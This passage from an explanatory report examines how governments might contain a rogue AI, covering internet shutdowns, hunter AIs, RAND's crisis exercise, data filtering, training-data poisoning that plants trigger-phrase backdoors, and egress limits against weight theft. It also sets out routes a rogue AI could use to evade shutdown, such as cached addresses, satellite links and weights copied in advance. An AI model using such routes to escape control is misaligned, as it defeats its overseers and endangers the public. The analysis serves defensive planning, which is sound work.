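One plan is to stop networks from finding routes to each other. The internet consists of many thousands of separate networks, which constantly send their neighbours announcements of the addresses they can reach. If the large companies at its core all withdrew these announcements at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. To do this, the United States would have to control nearly all of those companies at the same time, and many are foreign. Other network operators would notice and try to undo the change. A capable AI might also build new routes through smaller networks.

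Another target is the domain name system, which turns memorable names into numeric addresses. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of this system, and nine of those organisations are based in the United States. The others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all friendly countries, so Vermeer considers this the more politically manageable option. It would not take effect at once, because other servers keep temporary copies of the information, but he expects most lookups to fail after about a day.

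An accident in Germany was a small example of this. On 5 May 2026 the registry for names ending in .de made a mistake while changing a cryptographic key, and many computers rejected every .de address for several hours. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare reveals what’s behind major internet outages* (2026) reports that web pages failed to load and e-mails bounced, although the network itself kept working.

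A program that already has the numeric addresses it needs can keep working when domain names fail. An AI could store these addresses in advance, as many botnet operators do. Attacking domain names would therefore disrupt people's activities immediately but might barely affect the AI.

The remaining approach is to disconnect the equipment. There are more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and over 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Traffic is concentrated enough that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables could disrupt most of it. But large companies have private links, and satellites would still work. Complete disconnection would need thousands of people at hundreds of sites and the agreement of almost every country.

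An incomplete shutdown could still be useful, because copying weights over a slow link can take days. But the same link can easily carry short text messages, so copies already running could continue to coordinate.

All three methods would also hinder the response. People would still have to find and remove the AI, and they would have to organise this without the internet.

### What Iran's shutdowns stopped

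National internet shutdowns are common. The campaign group Access Now and its partners counted at least 313 deliberate shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, according to Vodafone. Some are very short. In April 2026, Sudan cut off the internet ten times, for about three and a half hours each time, to stop students cheating in exams.

Iran's internet shutdowns were much longer. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) describes two nationwide shutdowns in 2026, from 8 to 25 January and from 1 March to 26 May. The second lasted 86 days by the paper's count. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, counts 88 days and dates the start to 28 February, the day of American and Israeli attacks on Iran. Cloudflare (2026) also reports that traffic from Iran stayed near zero for almost two weeks in January.

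A government with enough control over its country's connections can evidently cut off nearly all of the country's traffic for months. Iran could do this because its foreign traffic passes through a few points that the state controls. The United States has no comparable set of gateways, and the world as a whole certainly has none.

The shutdowns also left many systems running. Iran has spent years building a domestic network that can work without foreign connections. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (2026) reports that in the days before the January blackout, the authorities often limited users to domestic services. In a country like this, a shutdown would cut off an AI's copies from those abroad, but copies on the domestic network might still be able to reach each other, and all the copies would still have electricity and processors.

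Some connections to the outside world seem to have survived as well. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found that some of the connections that appeared to survive used foreign providers, so their traffic never passed through the point where Iran was blocking traffic. Some Iranians also used smuggled satellite terminals. An AI looking for a way out would need only a few such connections.

The shutdown was also hard to observe accurately from outside. Iran mostly let its networks keep announcing their addresses but discarded the traffic, so 80 to 88% of its address blocks still appeared reachable. When service returned, scans showed about three million Iranian devices, most of which did not exist, because equipment at the border was sending false replies. If countries agreed to shut down their networks together, they would have to test each other's connections directly instead of only watching the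 announcements.

Al Jazeera's *24 ساعة بلا إنترنت.. كيف يشل انقطاع الشبكة اقتصاد الدول؟* quotes an official of Iran's chamber of commerce who put the direct economic cost of an internet shutdown at $30 million to $40 million a day, and up to $80 million with indirect effects. Over 86 days, that comes to between $2.6 billion and $3.4 billion directly, and up to nearly $7 billion in all. A model from NetBlocks, which monitors internet access, gives a similar direct cost of $37.4 million a day.

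A one-day shutdown in Egypt, whose economy is about as large as Iran's, would cost $125.1 million under the same model. World output is roughly 330 times that of either country, so scaling up the two estimates gives a global cost of about $12 billion to $41 billion a day. This range is very rough and probably too low, because a global shutdown would leave fewer working services to fall back on and richer countries rely more on the internet.

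Internet traffic in Iran reached 40% of its earlier level the day after service returned and later settled at about 59%, according to Help Net Security. That was close to its level in February, between the two shutdowns, so traffic had still not recovered from the January shutdown.

### Sending other software after the AI

Vermeer's third option is to fight the rogue AI with software, and he describes two kinds. "Digital vermin", an idea he credits to his RAND colleague Edward Geist, would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up processing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. A "hunter/killer AI" would break into infected machines and remove the rogue AI.

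Vermeer considers this approach more likely to work than the other two, but still highly speculative. No such tools exist, and the rogue AI might destroy the tools or secure its machines against them.

A crude version of the hunter appeared in 2003, when an unknown programmer released Welchia. This worm entered Windows computers through the same flaw as a harmful worm called Blaster, deleted Blaster and installed Microsoft's patch. The programmer also gave it an expiry date. But Welchia overloaded many networks as it searched for more computers, and it disrupted the US State Department's system for checking visa applicants. Welchia followed simple instructions, and Blaster could not adapt to it. An AI able to change its own methods could do more damage and would be harder to predict.

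Digital vermin would cause harm even if they worked as intended, because they would slow down machines belonging to hospitals, banks and ordinary people. Vermeer would like them to have a kill switch for use after the crisis, but he points out that the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first.

Controlling the hunter AI is even harder. To beat an AI that acts freely, it may need similar freedom, and then its makers could lose control of it too. But they could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to gather stolen computing power bit by bit. Vermeer thinks this advantage might make up for the restrictions they placed on the hunter.

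He suggests using the options in layers, for example by sending out the hunter first, then restricting the internet, and keeping the nuclear option for last. But the hunter needs a network to reach infected computers. The rogue AI can keep spreading during the hunt if the government leaves the internet on, but if the government turns it off, somebody has to carry the hunter to each site or install it beforehand.

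### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND has also tried to find out what officials would do in such a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour exercises that began in spring 2025. The 50 participants played senior members of the US National Security Council. Seventeen were current or former government officials or staff, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other research organisations.

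In the first turn, a huge cyberattack hits driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and power and water systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks hit other countries. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that AI agents beyond anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems around the world and begun taking over factories, and nobody knows their goals.

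The players' advice in the first turn depended on whom they suspected:

| Suspected attacker | Advice |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Form a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it |
| A rogue AI | Work with China quickly to lock down networks and stop the spread |

The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking it for help with American networks. Guessing wrong could therefore be disastrous, as could waiting too long to be sure. The players looked for steps that would make sense in every case, such as protecting critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised and planning how to disable dangerous robots.

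The exercise made identification easier than it might be in reality, because the organisers told the players the answer in the second turn. After the Hugging Face intrusion was disclosed, linking it to OpenAI's agents took four days, even though neither company had a reason to mislead the other. Governments that suspected one another of an attack would share evidence much less readily. A hostile AI might also plant false evidence.

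Once they knew an AI was responsible, the players in all four exercises wanted to counterattack, but they didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted a list of the infrastructure that most needed to be unplugged, but had to start from the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then.

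The players disagreed about what to ask of the public. Some wanted civilians to help, possibly by destroying dangerous machines. Others feared that people would smash equipment the government needed for the response. In one exercise, players realised that the AI might have compromised the phone and internet networks they would need to give the public any instructions.

The players wanted secure communications, a private channel to Beijing and a plan worked out with robot and vehicle makers, all of which would be fairly cheap to arrange in advance. A two-hour discussion can't show whether any of this would stop an AI, and the players had no time to prepare. Still, it is worrying that people with experience in senior government jobs didn't know which systems they could switch off or whom to call.

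### Matching the response to the danger

Gruetzemacher, who reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication, provides part of the plan the players lacked. He divides responses into three classes by how disruptive they are. He also distinguishes an AI that deliberately resists control from an accident, such as many trading or logistics systems reacting to one another faster than people can follow.

| Class | Against an AI that resists control | After an accident |
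|---|---|---|
| 0: no more than a single data centre | Closer monitoring, isolating the system, sending other AI against it | Automatic kill switches, human approval at set points |
| 1: serious restrictions on infrastructure | Shutting down networks and groups of data centres, with help from other countries | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing national networks |
| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Cutting off power and production | Shutdowns across several countries, separating their infrastructure |

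For accidents, he recommends circuit-breakers, which act automatically and are easy to reset. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when readings leave the safe range. The systems can restart once they are no longer triggering each other. Installing circuit-breakers now would be fairly uncontroversial, but he thinks they are mostly unsuitable for the Class 2 measures because a false alarm would do so much harm.

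An AI that resists needs a different approach, because it can adapt to whatever people do. He proposes a series of increasingly severe steps, each with approval from a higher level of government than the last. Responders would keep each measure in place until they confirmed that the threat was gone.

There may be few useful levels of response between the lowest and the highest. Gruetzemacher expects that an AI which has spread beyond one data centre will probably be in more than two or three, so the response might have to expand from one building directly to a whole region. He also warns that Class 1 measures rely on the AI needing infrastructure that the authorities can reach. If it has moved to consumer devices, switching off the large data centres may not be enough.

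His rule for choosing a class is that the damage from the incident should be roughly as large as the damage the response would cause. This seems too simple, for two reasons. Damage the AI has already done is no reason to shut anything down, since a shutdown can prevent only what would come next. The rule also leaves out the chance that the response fails. Suppose that a shutdown would cost $2 trillion and has a 20% chance of stopping the AI. It is worth ordering only if success would prevent more than

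$2 trillion ÷ 0.2 = $10 trillion

of further damage. Given Vermeer's doubts about the global options, the bar for using them should be much higher than the harm they cause.

Better preparation would make leaders more willing to order a shutdown in time, because they could expect people to get through it safely. Gruetzemacher suggests starting with food supplies, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global disaster, and then looking at medicines and backup power. These preparations would also help after a solar storm or an ordinary cyberattack, which makes them easier to justify to voters who doubt that an AI will ever escape.

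### Turning everything back on

Restoring networks and power can also restore the AI. Gruetzemacher emphasises that if responders lift containment before removing the threat, they have to start over. Similarly, the Emotet botnet returned within a year of police taking it down. An AI might come back better prepared, having seen how people tried to stop it.

He therefore treats removing the threat as a separate stage, to be finished before normal life resumes. He would use Vermeer's hunter/killer AI at this stage, since it can't cut off an AI's supplies as quickly as a shutdown can. He also suggests that data centres restart in a "safe mode" that allows only diagnostic checks. If the government has cut the power, it could keep the networks disconnected when the electricity returns, so that a surviving copy could run on its own machine but not spread.

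The surest method he describes is to leave some of the restrictions in place indefinitely, or to replace the network and computing equipment altogether. He doubts that anyone would do this unless the AI had nearly destroyed civilisation. A milder version, in which hospitals and water systems stay permanently off the public internet, may be more realistic.

Every extra day of searching would also add to the damage done by the shutdown. Searchers could never be certain that they had found every copy, because one might remain on a disk somewhere. If the AI stayed quiet, each week without an incident would make reconnecting look safer, even if the risk had not changed. Countries would also have to agree on when to reconnect, because one that did so too early could let a surviving copy spread to any others that were back online.

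## Withholding and spoiling data

The plans for stopping a rogue AI target the machines and networks that run it. Withholding or spoiling training data can be done earlier, while a developer is still building the model. Website owners can refuse to let AI companies copy their pages, developers can leave dangerous material out of their training data, and saboteurs can try to spoil whatever developers collect.

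None of this changes a finished model, because training has already turned the data into weights.

### Asking crawlers to stay away

AI developers gather much of their training text with crawlers, programs that fetch web pages automatically. A website can publish a file called robots.txt that lists crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot or Anthropic's ClaudeBot, and the pages each may fetch. A crawler can ignore the file.

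*terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a stronger system, cites figures showing that restrictions on AI crawlers covered almost none of the tokens in large training collections in April 2023 and more than 5% by April 2024. For the most actively maintained sites, the share was over a quarter.

A more recent count looks at websites instead of text. In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025), 64.1% of the robots.txt files had only general rules for all crawlers. Among sites with rules for particular crawlers, 19.9% named GPTBot and 14.7% named ClaudeBot. GPTBot therefore appeared in roughly

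0.359 × 0.199 ≈ 7%

of all the files. Some of those sites were inviting it in, since *terms.txt* notes that GPTBot is both the AI crawler that sites most often forbid and the one they most often expressly allow. A count of sites also gives a small blog the same weight as a national newspaper.

Losing this much text would probably do little harm to a large developer. In 2022 DeepMind researchers fitted a formula to hundreds of training runs. In that formula, the part of a model's error that comes from having limited data is proportional to D^−0.28, where D is the number of training tokens. Losing 5% of the tokens multiplies that part by

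0.95^−0.28 ≈ 1.014,

an increase of 1.4%. Losing a quarter of them increases it by about 8%. The formula assumes that the missing pages are like the rest, which is too kind to the developer, because well-maintained sites are more likely to close. A medical publisher's archive may have no good substitute.

### Which crawlers obey

The best-known companies mostly follow the file's instructions. *Web Crawler Restrictions* cites research finding that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl, a non-profit web archive, all did so. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites a similar result for the major AI crawlers, but also a study that found only moderate compliance among AI bots. Some of those that didn't comply were other programs posing as AI bots.

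*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) tested crawlers with progressively stricter versions of a website's robots.txt file. The first set a 30-second wait between pages, the next limited crawlers to certain pages, and the last barred most of them from the whole site. The crawlers obeyed some of these directives and ignored others.

Some companies have apparently disguised their crawlers. In August 2025 Cloudflare reported that Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, was fetching pages from sites that had blocked its declared crawler. Cloudflare said Perplexity used undeclared crawlers and kept changing the networks they came from.

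### Cloudflare blocks by default

Cloudflare passes traffic between visitors and about a fifth of the world's websites, so it can refuse to deliver a page to a crawler it recognises. Its customers have been able to block all AI crawlers with one click since July 2024, according to The Decoder's *Cloudflare replaces its blanket AI bot block with granular controls*.

On 1 July 2025 Cloudflare (2025) announced that it would block AI crawlers by default unless they had permission. CJR's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Bots from Scraping Web Content Without Permission* (2025) explains that until then, crawlers could copy a customer's site unless the customer had blocked them. Under the new default, site owners don't need to know about a crawler such as GPTBot to keep it out.

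A year later Cloudflare divided AI traffic into search, training and agents. Lee and Becker announced for the company in *Your site, your rules* that from 15 September 2026, new domains would by default block training crawlers and agents on pages with advertisements. Search crawlers would still be allowed, because they send visitors back to the site.

Some crawlers collect pages for search and training at the same time. *Cloudflare's Web Crawler Flare-Up* reproduces Cloudflare figures in which 51.8% of crawling was for training, 36.6% for mixed purposes and 8.6% for search alone. Google lets a site opt out of having its pages used to train Gemini, but the same crawler still fetches them, so the site has to trust Google not to train on them.

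Under Cloudflare's new rules, a customer who blocks training also blocks the mixed crawlers that Google, Microsoft and Apple use for both search and training, unless the customer has opted out of the change. A shop that finds its buyers through Google would lose far more than Google would. Cloudflare wants the companies to run separate crawlers, and its best chance of getting them to do so is for many sites to block the mixed ones at once.

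Cloudflare still has to recognise a crawler to stop it. It can withdraw its approval of a crawler across all the sites it serves, which gives companies that identify their crawlers honestly a reason to behave. This threat doesn't deter developers that hide their crawlers, because they have no approval to lose.

### Data strikes

In a data strike, users act together to stop supplying data or to delete what they have supplied. Some users of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, tried this in May 2024 by deleting or defacing their answers after the site agreed to provide data to OpenAI. Stack Overflow restored the answers and suspended some of the accounts.

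The users had little leverage because the site and many other people had copies of their answers. One person's answers are also a tiny part of a training set, so a great many people would have to join a strike before a developer noticed. They would have to keep it up for years to affect several generations of models.

The experts whom developers pay to write and grade training examples are in a stronger position. There are fewer of them, and nobody can have copied work they haven't done yet. But they would lose their pay, and a developer could hire others.

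### Archives and synthetic data

A website that closes to crawlers today can withhold only what it publishes from now on. Common Crawl has been saving pages since 2008 and lets anyone download them, and the large developers have their own collections. New companies without such a stock of old text, in the terms used earlier, may suffer most when websites close. That would strengthen the large developers, which many publishers are angry with.

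Publishers often block archives too. As *terms.txt* explains, robots.txt can't distinguish a commercial training crawler from one that serves an archive or researchers. Historians may therefore lose pages that AI companies had already copied.

Other material replaces some of the data that is withheld. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) tracked English-language articles from Pravda, a network of websites that spreads Russian propaganda. Common Crawl held 37 of these articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. That is very little among billions of pages, but DFRLab expects it to skew models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. The effect should grow if reliable news sites block crawlers and propaganda sites don't.

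Developers can also make their own data by using a model to generate text, called synthetic data, for training another model or for further training the same one. Microsoft's Phi-4, released in December 2024, relied heavily on synthetic data. The method suits mathematics and programming particularly well, because a computer can check answers and discard the wrong ones.

Synthetic data works less well for facts about the world, since a model can't generate news of events it has no data on. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on other models' output gradually lose rare information and get worse. Later researchers found that keeping the original human text in the training data largely prevents this. A developer with a good archive can therefore use synthetic data for a long time, and a publisher that refuses to share its text mainly deprives the developer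 of recent and specialised material.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can make its own model safer by withholding dangerous material from the training data. This matters most for open models, because anyone who downloads one can remove the refusals and filters its developer added. Removing them does not reveal dangerous material that the model never learned.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried withholding data from language models with 6.9 billion parameters, which they trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They wanted the models to know ordinary biology but not topics related to biological weapons.

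The filter checked each document against a list of suspicious terms and kept any with fewer than two of them. It could pass the others to a small AI classifier that judged the whole text. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The strictest version left out the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms, about 8% of the documents in the main training set.

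The researchers then tested the models with questions on biology that was relevant to weapons but not itself hazardous. A model could score 46% on the original multiple-choice set by always choosing the longest of the four answers. So the researchers dropped the questions that other models could guess from the answers alone, and added a test in which the model never saw the possible answers side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the added test, and filtering did not reduce their general knowledge.

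An attacker can try to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of text. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant text. Fine-tuning on unrelated text, as a company might do for its own purposes, didn't restore the knowledge either.

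That is strong resistance by the field's standards, but it is cheap to overcome. The attack used about one token for every 1,800 in the original training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100 in computing. They assume that the attacker has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model. Many people couldn't meet those conditions, but a competent small group could.

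The filter did not help when someone gave the model the missing information while it was running. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, paired each with the summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer, and found that the filtered models did well. A model with a search tool could therefore look up much of what the filter had removed, although a person could use the same tool without the model.

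A second safeguard, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. It stopped the models from using the supplied summaries, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

This weakness can be useful when a model stays on the developer's servers. The developer could keep the sensitive material in a separate database and give only trusted researchers access to it, so everyone else would get a model that had never learned the material.

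### Viruses missing from Evo 2

Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA, is the best-known real example of such filtering. Its developers wanted to avoid spreading the ability to design viruses that harm people, so they left viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi, out of the training data.

Two groups have tried to undo this by fine-tuning. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that some of the missing ability returned quickly. It carried over easily to close relatives of the viruses used for fine-tuning, but much less to more distant ones. On a test of predicting the effects of mutations, the model's average correlation with laboratory results rose from 0.034 to 0.164, a large improvement but still a poor result, since 1 would be a perfect match.

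Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, tested how well a fine-tuned Evo 2 could predict which mutations would help the COVID-19 virus escape antibodies. It scored 0.59, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while an existing specialised tool scored 0.8. For this task, a malicious user would have gained nothing by fine-tuning Evo 2 to restore its abilities, though a general model may be useful for tasks that no specialised tool covers.

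Neither group had an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so they couldn't measure how much the exclusion had removed. Maiwald and colleagues solved this problem by training their own protein models, some with viral proteins and some without. The filter became more effective as the models grew. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered models at predicting mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins.

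Fine-tuning on the missing data restored nearly all the lost performance, at a cost of under $80 for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters. The computing needed rose faster than model size. On the language modelling test, restoring the largest model took roughly 30 to 80 times as much computing as restoring a model one-twentieth its size. Restoring a model 100 times larger than the largest one tested would therefore probably cost more than $8,000, which might put off an individual but not a government.

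However, the models needed the right data to recover. When the researchers excluded only some families of viruses, the damage stayed mostly within those families, so training on other viruses did not make up for the missing data. Since the computing is cheap, controlling access to the data could be the more useful safeguard. Wei and colleagues' results suggest that such a control would have to cover whole groups of related viruses.

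### Keeping new biological data off the open web

In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose such controls for newly created data. They divide biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels. Level 0 covers the vast majority of data and has no restrictions. Level 4 is for data that could teach a model how changes to a potential pandemic virus make it spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, a podcast newsletter, about 1% of data would need extra restrictions.

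For the most sensitive data, the proposal relies on secure research environments. Approved scientists send their programs to run on isolated machines where the data is held, and only results that somebody has checked may leave. If a program trains a model on highly hazardous data, the weights also stay inside. Health researchers already use similar systems for patients' records, though not for very large training runs.

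Data owners could also plant decoys, which are false records that no honest project should need. Anyone who opened one would draw attention. The owners would have to design the decoys carefully, because a bad one could end up in real research.

Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed the framework. Bloomfield and colleagues describe the endorsement more modestly, as support for data controls to prevent harmful uses of AI. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), a shorter paper in *Science*, says the endorsement came after the 50th-anniversary Asilomar Conference, which commemorated a 1975 meeting on the risks of genetic engineering.

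One weakness of the proposal is that much viral data is already public, and nobody can recall it. Black and colleagues, for example, used public sequences to fine-tune Evo 2. The proposal could still keep future, more informative data sets out of reach. It assumes that laboratory measurements of what a virus does are especially valuable for training. If models learn to predict this from genetic sequences alone, as some already do to a degree, the restrictions would protect the wrong data.

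Yassif, a biosecurity specialist at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, also favours tiered access but says it is still unclear how broad the controls must be. Overly broad restrictions would slow work on vaccines. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any virus causing a serious outbreak, because scientists then need to share data quickly.

### Poisoning a training set

Poisoning means placing documents in a training set so that the model learns something its developer didn't intend. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison because they train on so much text.

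Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found otherwise. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. It trained 72 models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each training set. A hundred documents failed, but 250 were enough at every size. For the largest models, they held about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or

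420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%.

The poisoned data gave the model a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a trigger phrase. The model wrote gibberish when a prompt contained the phrase and otherwise worked normally.

This is a narrow effect, and the largest models in the experiment were much smaller than today's leading ones. The researchers also installed a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, and found that further training on clean text weakened it. More worryingly, when they poisoned fine-tuning data, the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the total.

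### Poison Fountain

In January 2026 a group of people who said they worked in the AI industry launched Poison Fountain, a campaign to poison training data. It asks website owners to add links that lead AI crawlers to corrupted material. Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) describes the campaign's aim as weakening AI models. The Register's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them* says that the October 2025 study inspired the project, and that the article's source works for a large American technology company and asked to remain anonymous.

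The study gives little support to the campaign's aim. Its 250 documents trained a model to give one response to one phrase, and the researchers deliberately left the model's other behaviour intact. Making a model generally worse is a different task and would probably take far more material. When O'Brien and colleagues added false biology to their own training data, the false material unexpectedly barely slowed the model's relearning of the real facts during fine-tuning, and often raised its test scores.

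Developers can also look for the poisoned data. They already discard duplicates, spam and nonsense, and a public campaign gives them samples to study. If they find that some got through, they can go back to an earlier checkpoint and train again without it. In a Hacker News discussion titled *Poison Fountain*, one commenter doubted that the leading companies would ever give up because of such a campaign. Another replied that even a temporary setback would give people time for other action. A third saw the campaign as a way to get companies to pay publishers for data, since those that did would get clean copies.

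That last purpose makes more sense than stopping AI, but poisoning is a risky way to achieve it. A company may not discover that its model learned from corrupted data until customers are already using it for medical questions or for code that runs in a power station. Poisoning makes the model less reliable but still able to do harm. If it installs a backdoor, anyone who discovers the trigger can use it. Smaller companies and university researchers would suffer more than the richest developers, who can best afford to clean their data.

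Someone who expects advanced AI to kill everyone might accept these harms in return for a long delay, but there is little reason to expect one. A company that struggled with poisoned web pages could turn to its archives or to synthetic data.

### Cutting off a running system's data

Cutting off live data, such as search results and prices, affects a running system immediately. When OpenAI denied its agents outbound network access in July 2026, for example, the agents could no longer get information from the web or use it to reach outside systems.

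Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who published a false article on his own website ranking himself as the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating it. They probably found the article by searching the web, not through training as Schneier's title suggests, since developers don't train and release new models in a day. Cutting off their search would have removed this falsehood at once, but also their access to that day's real news. It would not remove a falsehood learned in training, which stays in the model's weights.

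How much an agent loses when it is cut off from data depends on its job. An agent tidying up a company's own code can carry on if it has the files, while a shopping agent can do almost nothing. A customer-service agent that can't reach the order records can still explain the returns policy, but it can't find a missing parcel.

The new Cloudflare settings could cause such losses on a large scale, because they block both training crawlers and agents that fetch pages for a user. But an agent that controls an ordinary web browser may be hard to tell from a person. Lee and Becker admit that as automated traffic blends with human traffic, their system of trust may not extend to users who need to stay anonymous.

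A data interruption can be dangerous if the agent doesn't detect it. A trading agent that loses its price feed might keep buying based on an hour-old price. The program around the model should check the age of each price and block trades that rely on outdated ones. Ordinary software can do this, so the check doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

Filtering works better when the model also has no access to outside text, because it then can't look up what was filtered out. A company can block that access on its own servers, but not for an open model, whose users can paste in any text they like.

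A rogue AI could save information in advance. A compressed copy of the text of English Wikipedia is roughly 25 gigabytes, about a fortieth the size of Kimi K2's weights. But saved data would not include what the authorities did afterward. Without live data, the news-monitoring program in Gruetzemacher's thought experiment could not use the news to time the AI's restart.

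## How far the comparison with supply lines and sieges holds

A rogue AI that saved an encyclopedia before it lost its connection would resemble a town that filled its granaries before a siege. Some of the lessons soldiers and historians have drawn from sieges apply surprisingly well to AI systems, but others would be misleading.

### Feeding an army and surrounding it

Van Creveld (2023), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a history of logistics first published in 1977, argues that a commander must be able to give each soldier about 3,000 calories a day before he can even think about manoeuvre or battle. Bread contains roughly 2,500 calories per kilogram, so an army of 50,000 that ate nothing else would need

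50,000 × 3,000 ÷ 2,500 = 60,000 kilograms,

or 60 tonnes a day. If it had 20,000 horses, each eating about 10 kilograms of fodder, they would need another 200 tonnes. Soldiers could carry only a few days' food, so an army that lost the road to its depot had to live off the land, retreat or fight its way out.

Van Creveld complains that armies in history books often seem able to march in any direction at almost any speed. Stories about an AI escaping "into the internet" make a similar mistake, since a model like Kimi K2 can run only where it has 16 accelerators.

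*The Art of War*, the Chinese treatise attributed to Sun Tzu, advises a general to leave a surrounded enemy a way out. The usual explanation is that trapped soldiers will fight to the death, whereas a visible way out will make them think about escaping. The book also recommends putting one's own troops where they cannot retreat, so that they fight harder.

The advice to leave a besieged side a way out is good when people control the AI system. Anthropic could get its two models back after the June 2026 order by building a new classifier, and a state that feared sabotage might accept inspections if they would end the threat. But the way out has to be an offer to people, because a network connection left open for a rogue AI would let it copy itself.

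### Operation Strangle

Armies also attack supplies from a distance. Interdiction means stopping or delaying men and supplies on their way to the front, usually by bombing roads and railways.

In March 1944 German troops held a fortified line across Italy south of Rome. Allied ground attacks had failed at Cassino, and the front was quiet while the Allies prepared a new offensive, which freed their air forces for other work. *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the official American history, describes a directive of 19 March to reduce the flow of supplies until the Germans could no longer maintain their forces in central Italy. The Allies called the campaign Operation Strangle, and railway marshalling yards were among its first targets.

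By 11 May they had flown over 50,000 sorties and dropped more than 26,000 tons of bombs, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *1944* (2024). Other accounts give less than half as many sorties but a similar weight of bombs.

The Germans stayed where they were. Sallagar's RAND study, *Operation STRANGLE (Italy, Spring 1944)* (1972), finds that the bombing hurt their supplies less than the Allies had expected. But it paralysed their movements once the Allied armies attacked, an effect few people had foreseen, and this contributed a great deal to the victory. Sallagar asks whether the planners should have tried to deny the Germans mobility from the start.

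The quiet front probably helped the Germans in April, because an army that isn't fighting uses little fuel or ammunition. The offensive forced them to use more of both while also having to move. *War of attrition* (Harrison and Voth, 2024) finds something similar in the wider economic war between Britain and Germany, where neither country fell to economic warfare alone and its effects appeared only in combination with battlefield losses. *Economic warfare* (Harrison, 2023) treats economic and military action as complements, each making the other more effective.

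The botnet takedowns fit this pattern. TrickBot, which lost only servers, recovered sooner than Emotet, which also lost its infected computers.

### Supplies and movement

Another RAND study, Higgins's *Military Movements and Supply Lines as Comparative Interdiction Targets* (1970), quantified Sallagar's distinction. An American infantry division needed about 4,000 vehicles to move by road. On a paved road the column would be 150 miles long and take ten hours to pass a single point. Higgins estimated that moving the division took up six to eight times as much of a road's capacity as bringing it a day's supplies, and 127 to 145 times as much of a railway's. An army can also stockpile supplies in advance but not mobility, so a division delayed on the road may miss the battle.

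Moving a model takes much more capacity than its everyday traffic too. Suppose that one copy of a trillion-parameter model writes 5,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each. In a day it sends out

5,000 × 4 × 86,400 ≈ 1.7 × 10⁹ bytes,

or 1.7 gigabytes. Its weights take up 1,000 gigabytes, nearly 600 times as much. A much busier copy would bring the ratio down, but it would still be large.

A data centre can therefore limit its outgoing link to a speed that easily handles customers' text but makes stealing the weights impractical. At 10 megabits per second, the text in this example would use less than 2% of the link, while the weights would take more than nine days to send. Anthropic's limits on outgoing data work on the same principle. This form of mobility denial barely affects the model's ordinary users.

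The comparison fails if somebody copies the weights early. A division has to travel when the battle requires it, but a model can be copied to another site months beforehand and stored there until it is needed. Slowing the network link after that has no effect on the copy.

### The minimum cut

An air force with a limited number of bombers needs to know which rail links to hit. *Fundamentals of a Method for Evaluating Rail Net Capacities* (Harris and Ross, 1955), a secret RAND study for the US Air Force, identified them for the western Soviet Union and eastern Europe.

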